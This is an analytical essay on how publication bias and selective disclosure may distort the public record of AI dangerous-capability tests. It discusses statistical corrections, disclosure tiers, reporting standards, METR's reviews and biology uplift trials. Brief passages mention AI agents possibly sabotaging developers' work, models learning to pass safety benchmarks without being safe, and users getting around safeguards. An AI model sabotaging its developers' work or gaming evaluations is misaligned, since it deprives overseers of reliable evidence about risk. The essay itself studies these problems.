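Selection models estimate w(x), the publication probability in the bias formula. In the versions Larry Hedges developed, later with Jack Vevea, this probability changes in steps, usually at the thresholds for statistical significance. The analyst looks for the combination of true effects and publication probabilities that best explains the published results.

The mathematics does not require the probability of publication to rise with the size of the effect. When Andrews and Kasy applied such a model to laboratory experiments in economics, they estimated that insignificant results were only about 3 percent as likely to be published as significant ones. Of 18 published findings, two had a margin of error that included zero before they corrected for this selection, and at least twelve did afterwards. But in a collection of studies on whether mass deworming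 makes children heavier, they found a hint of the opposite pattern. Studies with no significant effect seemed more likely to be included, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no selection at all.

Published studies can reveal something about unpublished ones. One way is through replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment on new participants. Before any selection, a high first result followed by a low second one should be as common as the reverse. If the published pairs are unbalanced, the imbalance shows how publication depended on the first result. For instance, if dangerous first results were a tenth as likely to be published as safe ones, pairs with a safe original and a dangerous replication would outnumber the reverse by ten to one.

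This works only if researchers publish the replication regardless of its result. Andrews and Kasy note that the assumption could fail if, say, researchers published only replications that debunked the original. It would very probably fail for hazardous findings, because a laboratory that withholds a dangerous original has the same reason to withhold a dangerous replication. If laboratories applied the same rule to both, the published pairs would be balanced again and would show no sign of the selection.

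Replication projects also start with published claims. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) measures how much a literature overstates its success by subtracting the share of its claims that hold up from the share it presents as successful. For psychology, these shares are about 36 percent and 92 percent, a gap of 56 points. Both percentages cover only published claims, so an unreported dangerous capability would not change the measure, however well it held up.

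Selection models don't need replications if the published studies vary in precision. Without selection, results from imprecise studies should follow the same pattern as results from precise ones, only more widely scattered, so any other difference is evidence of selection. This assumes that large and small studies of a topic measure similar effects, which would be false if a developer ran its largest trials on the models that worried it most.

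Both approaches reveal only relative probabilities of publication. If laboratories publish every safe result and a tenth of the dangerous ones, the record will have the same pattern as if they published a tenth of the safe results and a hundredth of the dangerous ones. An analyst can correct the average in either case, because the bias is the same, but can't tell whether 90 or 99 percent of the dangerous findings are missing.

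The correction is simple if the relative probabilities of publication are known. If dangerous results are a tenth as likely to be published as other results, the analyst counts each one ten times. But this works only if at least one has been published. In the invented bell curve used earlier, 16 percent of results exceed 1 and count as dangerous. At a tenth of the usual chance of publication, they make up about 2 percent of published results, so a literature of ten studies has an 83 percent chance of containing none. The analyst could not then tell it from the literature of a field that never publishes a dangerous result.

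### What lies beyond a strict cutoff

Suppose instead that laboratories withhold every result above 1. Most AI systems have no dangerous effect, and their test results scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A few systems are extremely dangerous, with a true effect of 6. Random error would bring a test of one of these below 1 only about three times in ten million, so their results would almost never be published. The average published result would be −0.29 whether these systems made up 0, 2 or 20 percent of the total, though the true average would be 0, 0.12 or 1.2 respectively.

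An analyst might notice that the published results stop abruptly at 1. Andrews and Kasy treat a sudden jump like this as evidence of selection, since random error should smooth it out. The analyst might then assume that the full set of results follows a bell curve, fill in the missing 16 percent, and estimate a true average of 0. That estimate would be right in the harmless world but badly wrong in the one where a fifth of systems are extremely dangerous. The published results are the same in both worlds, so the estimate depends on the shape the analyst assumed.

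More sophisticated corrections have the same problem. Andrews and Kasy show how to adjust an individual published result so that it is as likely to be too high as too low. Their proof for results with normally distributed errors assumes that every possible result has some chance of being published. A few leaks would therefore help a statistician a good deal. A laboratory that published a random tenth of its dangerous results would leave outsiders far better informed than one that published none.

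### Settling for a range

An analyst can calculate how wrong the published answer could be without assuming how or why results were withheld. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to find these bounds by filling in the missing data with the best possible values, then the worst. If a field has run ten tests and published eight, none of which found a danger, the true number of dangerous results is between zero and two.

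The bounds are as wide as the share of missing data, so calculating them requires knowing how many tests were run. Without that number, eight reassuring publications could represent every test or only eight out of eighty. Bounds on an average also require a highest possible value. The proportion of beginners who complete a task can't exceed 100 percent, but the damage an attack could do has no such obvious limit.

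In 2020, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele proposed a different sort of stress test. They asked how strong publication bias would have to be to overturn a conclusion, rather than estimating how strong it is. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* explains the reasoning. If studies that support a claim are three times as likely to be published as those that don't, an analyst can compensate by giving the unsupportive studies three times the weight. In the worst case, where the preference for supportive studies is almost unlimited, the analyst averages only the unsupportive studies and checks whether the effect remains.

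The reversed version gives extra weight to the alarming studies. Suppose that eight equally precise trials found no gain from AI help and a ninth found a gain of 40 percentage points. The plain average is about 4 points. It rises to 20 if reassuring results are eight times as likely to be published as alarming ones, and approaches 40 as that ratio grows. People can then argue about whether a ratio of eight is believable, which is more useful than arguing about whether the literature is biased. But the adjusted average depends entirely on the ninth trial. If that trial were a fluke, giving it more weight would magnify the error, and if laboratories had withheld it, the average would be zero at any ratio.

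### When the methods disagree

Evan Carter and colleagues compared the main correction methods in 2019 by simulating literatures in which they knew the true effect. They varied the number of studies, the strength of publication bias, how much the true effect differed between studies, and how much researchers had adjusted their analyses to get the results they wanted. No method was best in all conditions, and some did well in certain conditions but badly in others. Carter's team advised analysts to use several methods and to check how each performs under plausible conditions. In all their simulations of publication bias, significant results in the expected direction were more likely to be published, so the simulations don't show which method would work best when such results are withheld.

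Different correction methods often give different estimates. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) criticizes analyses that use several methods for frequently ending without a clear conclusion. In its example, a simple average of published studies on ego depletion, the idea that using willpower wears it out, gave an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Corrected estimates and credible replications suggest an effect of less than 0.1, or none.

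When methods give conflicting results in psychology, researchers can resolve the conflict by running a large new experiment and publishing whatever it shows. But a new experiment on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may be as dangerous to publish as the old ones, so the disagreement could persist indefinitely.

### Checking the record against a complete list

A list of all the studies reduces most of these difficulties. Under the strict cutoff, the published results look the same whether extremely dangerous systems make up none, 2 percent or 20 percent of the total, but laboratories would have published 84, 82 or 67 percent of their tests, respectively. A count of all the tests, even without their results, is enough to distinguish the 20 percent case from the other two, provided that hazard is the only reason for not publishing. If laboratories also leave out dull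 results, readers can tell from the count how many results are missing, but not whether they were dangerous or dull.

Turner and colleagues had far more than a count, because drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. The companies must specify their methods in advance and later submit the results, including the raw data. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, and searched for a publication matching each trial.

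| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94 percent of the trials were positive, when the true figure was 51 percent. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication had inflated it by about a third. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11 to 69 percent.

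The 11 trials that journals presented as positive despite the FDA's verdict show why a list of studies isn't always enough. A count would have recorded them as published. But the articles highlighted a favourable result instead of the main outcome the company had specified beforehand, and nine of the 11 left that outcome out entirely. An AI developer could do much the same by publishing a test and emphasising the tasks on which the model was no help. Detecting this would require a record of what the developer originally planned to measure.

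*Publication bias in the social sciences*, a study of 221 survey experiments, found that about 60 percent of the strong results were published, compared with 50 percent of the mixed results and 20 percent of the nulls. Researchers had never written up 65 percent of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to whether they were published. Counting only papers submitted to journals would have missed most of the problem, so the study depended on a list of experiments made before they were run.

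The investigators received detailed replies from 26 researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen thought such results had no chance of publication, and nine had given priority to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those papers would not have known that a better experiment had produced a null result.

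These numbers give a rough benchmark for AI. If researchers publish only a fifth of their null results, laboratories would have to withhold more than four-fifths of their dangerous findings before those findings were underrepresented relative to null results in the published record. Nobody knows whether AI researchers leave null results unpublished at the same rate.

The antidepressant record later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47 percent of the negative trials, up from 11 percent, and the inflation of the average benefit had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. In the years between the two groups of drugs, new rules had required researchers to register clinical trials and report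 the results. The newer trials were also about three times as large, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement. Registration didn't guarantee publication, since five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, never appeared in a journal, but it did allow outsiders to find out that those trials existed.

### A secure register for misuse studies

Entries in a public register could help an attacker, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a secure, restricted one for uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would host it. Researchers would preregister their plans there, and independent reviewers would check the methods before data collection began. Legitimate auditors could later compare what the researchers did with what they had planned.

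Under the proposal, the institutes would also keep secure registries of results and combine data from different developers to spot trends. Plans alone would provide only a count of studies. With both plans and results, as Turner and colleagues had, an institute could calculate the bias directly by comparing the published trials with all of them, without a funnel plot or an assumed bell curve.

Advance review would also make null results more informative. Many published trials are too small to detect a worrying effect, so "no significant difference" may mean very little. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Researchers who want to report that a model is safe should also test whether any effect falls within limits they set beforehand. A register that recorded planned sample sizes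 would help an auditor distinguish eight informative null results from eight uninformative ones.

But the register would have to be complete, and the proposal doesn't explain how to achieve that. The FDA's list works because a company can't use a trial to win approval for a drug unless it has registered the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that funders make preregistration a condition of their grants, which would reach universities but not developers that pay for their own tests. Preregistration isn't an established practice in AI research either. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI research venues don't require it, and that a leading conference's workshops on it in 2020 and 2021 drew few submissions compared with the main event. If joining is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out, which would make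 the register another biased sample.

The scheme is also weaker for automated tests because a developer can run one on a model overnight and register it only if it likes the result. A company would struggle to run a drug trial secretly before deciding whether to register it, because the trial needs hundreds of patients and the cooperation of their doctors. The scheme suits trials with human participants much better, since these can take months to plan and carry out. For automated tests, it would probably need a rule that every model above a certain size undergo a fixed set of tests, so that the list didn't depend on anyone's decision to register.

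Outsiders would also have less access than they had to the drug files. For eight of the older antidepressants, Turner's team used documents that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. A repository designed to keep dangerous methods secret would presumably refuse such requests, so the public would have to trust the institute instead of the developer.

The institute could publish totals to reduce the trust required. Suppose it announced that researchers had registered 20 trials in a year and published 12, none of which found a serious danger. Manski's bounds would then put the true share of dangerous results between zero and 40 percent. If it added that six of the eight unpublished trials had found nothing, the upper limit would fall to 10 percent. People who think the record exaggerates the danger would also predict that most of the missing trials found nothing.

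The totals could be hazardous if they were too specific. If the institute reported that one of two trials on a particular class of virus had gone unpublished because of its result, an attacker would know where to look. The institute could instead group trials into broad fields, or combine several years in one report. Publishing anything useful would be hardest in the register's first few years, when each field had only a handful of trials.

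## Company rules and model reports: what is left out

Until such a register exists, outsiders will learn about tests for dangerous abilities mainly from model reports, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and risks. Developers decide what goes into these reports. They have put some of their rules in writing, so outsiders can check whether a company's disclosures depend on what it found.

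### Three tiers of disclosure

The clearest written rule is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 brief from an industry body for large AI developers. It sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers, according to who should see it. Some items can move to a different tier depending on the test's result.

| Who should see it | Items with a fixed tier | Items whose tier may depend on the result |
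|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question; field of biology; outline of methods; participants' backgrounds; methods for public benchmarks; results on public benchmarks; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed methods | Full descriptions of possible attacks; detailed analysis of results; ways of enhancing the model |
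| The developer and a few others who need it, such as national security agencies | Training data; private test sets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

(A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, usually marked automatically.)

Eight of the 18 items are in the right-hand column. Arguably ten belong there because, according to footnotes, groups may want to be vague about the branch of biology and who took part, depending on the results.

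The Forum also reports some experts' view that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check that claim, and the details are less likely to help an attacker if the model was no use for the dangerous task. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish only something general, such as the overall level of risk.

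This rule is unusually explicit in making publication depend on the result. The more dangerous the result, the less gets published, so the public record will tend to make AI look safer than it is.

Suppose ten models take the same test, marked out of 100. Seven of them average 35, and their developers publish the scores. The other three score 70, 80 and 95, and their developers publish only the words "high risk". Anyone who averages the published scores will get 35, when the average for all ten is 49.

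Disclosing that a model is "high risk" still prevents a much worse mistake. Every developer published a risk level, so a regulator can see that three of the ten models are dangerous. That part of the record is unbiased because developers publish the level whatever the result. Readers lose only the finer detail, such as the difference between 70 and 95.

That loss grows as models improve. Once most new models cross the threshold, they get the same label, and readers can no longer see how quickly the danger is increasing. The leading developers may have reached this point in biology. According to Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from saying their models had no dangerous capabilities to saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biological ones, all within a few months.

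The Forum does not insist that developers publish the risk level in every case. Main findings are among the items that can change tier, and the Forum says that even a high-level finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat. Developers could therefore withhold the risk level in the cases where the public would most want to know it.

The rule also makes alarming claims harder to check than reassuring ones. If a developer publishes its methods and sample tasks along with a claim that its model is harmless, outsiders have some chance of spotting a mistake, but they have little chance if it publishes only a risk level. That makes it hard to confirm a true alarm or to refute a false one raised out of caution or to impress investors.

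Testers do publish some alarming results in detail. The biosecurity group SecureBio reported that a model it tested before release beat the previous best scores on question-and-answer tests of biology, and that the model's potential to help experts plan an attack remained a critical concern. The Forum also sees some secrecy as temporary, and suggests that testers could share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

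### Showing the details to someone else

A fixed checklist would leave developers less room to decide what to report after seeing the results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed one for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test relates to, what score would rule that danger in or out, and a sample question.
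- **Test construction:** how many questions there were, what form they took, and who or what marked the answers.
- **Elicitation:** how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and whether its safeguards were switched on.
- **Performance:** the scores, their margins of error, and results under other conditions.
- **Baselines:** how well people did on the same test, or some other point of comparison.
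- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would prove it wrong, and whether anyone disagreed.

Elicitation matters because a low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. If the model's safeguards were on during the test, it may have refused questions it could have answered well. Someone who later got around the safeguards would find the model more dangerous than the published score suggested.

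Developers can leave hazardous details out of the public report without losing marks if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that party's statement about them, called an attestation. Often they can black out part of the material. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented sample question with the pathogen's name and the procedure's steps removed. Readers can still see that it requires a long laboratory protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test.

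An independent institute could also vouch for a reassuring result that a developer can't prove without publishing a dangerous test. If such attestation became cheap and routine, developers with safe models would have good reason to get it, and "too hazardous to publish" would be a much weaker excuse for developers who didn't.

The standard grades each reported test separately, and none of its 28 criteria requires developers to list every test they ran. A developer that ran ten tests and reported only the six most reassuring could get full marks on all six. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that they grade only reporting quality, so a developer can score well by fully describing a poor test.

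### What developers leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their main models, or too little to score.

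Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, but no report met that many for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Claude 4's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Gemini's met at most 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no specific conditions under which the developer would accept that its conclusion was wrong. Developers might have left out the first two because publishing them would be dangerous, although Reed and colleagues would have accepted an attestation in place of a sensitive detail. Danger is a poor explanation for the third omission, since an attacker would gain little from knowing what evidence would change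 a developer's mind.

An omission can make a model look less dangerous. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggested no progress. OpenAI asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, used a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.

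In the other example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores from published papers. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The missing scores were already public, so leaving them out did not keep any information from attackers. Still, two examples chosen to show why detail matters can't establish whether omissions usually make the risk look lower or higher.

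Developers also leave out a great deal when they have no danger to hide. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds, including mathematics and programming. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the settings used to run the model. Developers' own reports had the largest gaps. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 percent about half the time.

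A detail missing from a biology test is only weak evidence of danger, because it may have been left out for ordinary reasons such as haste or habit. Those are probably the reasons when the settings for a mathematics test are missing, since nobody keeps them secret to protect the public.

### Caution or self-interest

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and doubted that caution explained all the omissions. In one of their examples, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. People with only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that baseline, which would be 125 percent. The report didn't give the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that publishing the marking scheme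 might have been dangerous, but knowing the range wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

They argue that companies may have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because a dangerous result brings extra safety requirements. Even so, they think Anthropic was largely right to adopt stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, since the available tests couldn't rule out the danger.

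Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, offer a way to distinguish caution from self-interest. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four ways a company can keep people from learning about a risk. It can influence what research is done, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging the risk.

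Fear of misuse is mainly a reason to control who sees the results. It might occasionally justify not doing research that would itself create something dangerous. It doesn't justify skipping an ordinary safety test, making weak evidence look strong, or sounding more confident in public than in private. A company that does any of those things needs another explanation, which may be carelessness or lack of time rather than a wish to mislead.

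Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run any biological tests.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion about whether AI was speeding up AI research. This question matters because AI systems that build better AI systems could advance faster than people can manage. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it poor evidence about the overall level of risk.

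Anthropic's next report was worded differently in public and in private. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which METR had read and in which the company's best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

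The public wording left out a reason to be less worried and a reason to be more worried. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Saying that a figure is below a threshold is least informative when it is only just below, and here the difference was 0.03.

Companies also withhold information for openly commercial reasons. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it might help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, was commercially sensitive. Three weeks later METR published an assessment of the company. Anthropic had used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR considered most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. METR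 said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Ezell and Bucknall's categories don't settle the motive in that case. A company would give that reason whether it wanted to protect its lead over competitors or thought faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. Anthropic may well have both concerns. The public loses the same evidence in either case, as in Ding's model of laboratories that fear speeding up their rivals.

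### What evaluators can see and print

The value of an attestation is limited by the evaluator's access and freedom to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it included outside testers' findings in its own reports "where possible and relevant". That left OpenAI to decide which findings were relevant. Some testers also published their own accounts, as METR did for GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Sato said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

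In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but they had no editorial control over it. In the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

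Anthropic went further in October and gave a METR team access to its internal systems much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had supplied the six-member team with equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

### Redactions that readers can see

Unlike many secrecy arrangements, METR's agreement with Anthropic allows METR to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers then at least know that evidence is missing.

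METR used that right in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence that had shaped them most. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers who compare the report with METR's spring statement can see that its conclusions now rest much more heavily on hidden evidence.

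According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's published conclusion was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it could publish only part of its argument and that the redacted evidence made the case stronger. If so, readers saw the alarming conclusion but would tend to trust it less than they should. However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so the redacted evidence may not all have been alarming.

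Access has also let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect that.

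Attestations can vary in what they cover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a report on the risk that a model might undermine the company's work. METR read an unredacted copy and discussed the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined a report that contained no specific redactions to assess, but relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but stated that it had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate. A reader who knew only that an outside evaluator had checked both reports could easily miss this difference.

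Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a broader objection to relying on evaluators' judgment. She argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it's hard to tell whether a model that does well on a safety benchmark is safe or has merely learned to pass it. An accountant can vouch for a company's profits without publishing every invoice because accountants agree on what profit is. An evaluator of AI risk often has to decide what the evidence means, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't debate that interpretation. The objection is weaker for simple claims, such as a score on a fixed test, which are the kind that third parties are asked to vouch for under STREAM.

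METR's work at Anthropic also gives a rare hint of how much outsiders may be missing. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Adding the company's recent internal models raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. This is one measure at one company, and the difference comes from unreleased models, not from findings withheld as hazardous.

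The documents on biological testing don't show, even roughly, how many tests crossed a danger threshold or by how much. The Forum's tiers show only that its members have considered publishing less when a model is more dangerous, and the STREAM audit only lists details that three leading companies left out. If few tests crossed a threshold, the Forum's rule has hidden very little, but if most recent tests did, it could have removed most of the detail that a regulator would want.

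## Controlled experiments: trials of AI help with biology, and what AI agents choose to report

Uplift trials, which test people with and without AI help, come closest to measuring the danger directly. The published trials in biology also help test the claim that the open literature understates risk. Their results do not fit well with the idea that developers are withholding evidence that AI helps people with dangerous work. If they were, the trials they publish should show little help, and the worrying results should come mainly from outsiders.

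### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The nonprofit gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five biological tasks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The AI group could choose among the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters. Participants got safety training, a lesson in using AI and a description of what to achieve, but no instructions on how to do it. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

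The researchers registered the trial in advance. Their main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, breaks the results down by task.

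| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues also estimate that AI help made success about 1.42 times as likely. That estimate describes something different from their main result, in which 5.2 percent of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of people without it. The ratio of those rates is 0.79, so people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish, but only nine people succeeded across both groups. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with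 AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The 1.42 comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted afterwards because so few people had finished. The model combines the results of all five tasks, adjusting for task difficulty and participants' ability. It shows a modest overall benefit because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62) is the model's prediction for a "typical" task of the same kind that nobody in the trial attempted. The figure to compare with 0.79 is its estimate for completing the three core tasks, which is 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35). The model puts the chance that AI helped at all with the core tasks at about 78 percent.

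So the trial did not find that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to build a virus, nor did it show that AI was useless to them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Both are well below the 95 percent that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

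Some of the more detailed measures favoured AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and users found them less helpful as the weeks went by. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model, so people with more practice using the models might have got more out of them.

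An advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing the study and authorised publication. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design. Such a board makes publication depend on the result if it would approve a mild result but withhold an alarming one. Outsiders can't tell what it would have done if 40 percent of the AI group had succeeded. It could hardly have hidden the trial altogether, since the researchers had recruited through public advertisements and 153 people knew about it, but it could have cut the published account to a few vague sentences.

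Null results usually go unpublished, but this one was surprising because forecasters had expected AI to help much more. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. When experts expect a danger, failing to find it is newsworthy, so a null result has a much better chance of publication than it would in most fields.

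The results of a much smaller laboratory study leaned the other way, in favour of AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure using harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had succeeded. If AI made no difference, random assignment alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26 percent of the time.

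The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and think similar trials should focus on how AI helps people rather than on reaching statistical significance. They had tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

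### Better answers on a computer

AI helped novices far more when the work was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for novices and 22 percent for experts without it.

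The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since the interval is for one. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The sample was small. Ten participants from backgrounds such as English and philosophy did all the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who could program, did the rest, typically one task each.

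The study's most quoted finding about safeguards is also weaker than it sounds. According to the summary, 89.6 percent of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information. But according to the results section, they gave no indication of difficulty, so someone who never mentioned the safeguards would count as having had no trouble with them. On the other hand, the trial may understate what the models could do for a more trusting user. The models working alone often beat the novices using them, and a novice who had copied the best model's answers would have done better on many of the tests.

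Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio ran the study with researchers from two universities. They acknowledged that their alarming result could be hazardous in Bostrom's sense, because it draws attention to how far AI has lowered the barriers to dangerous biology, but argued that concealing it would leave governments unprepared. They published the totals and left out any detail that could serve as instructions. Scale AI said that running the study entirely on computers also limited the potential harm, since anyone who learned something dangerous would still have had to make it work in a laboratory.

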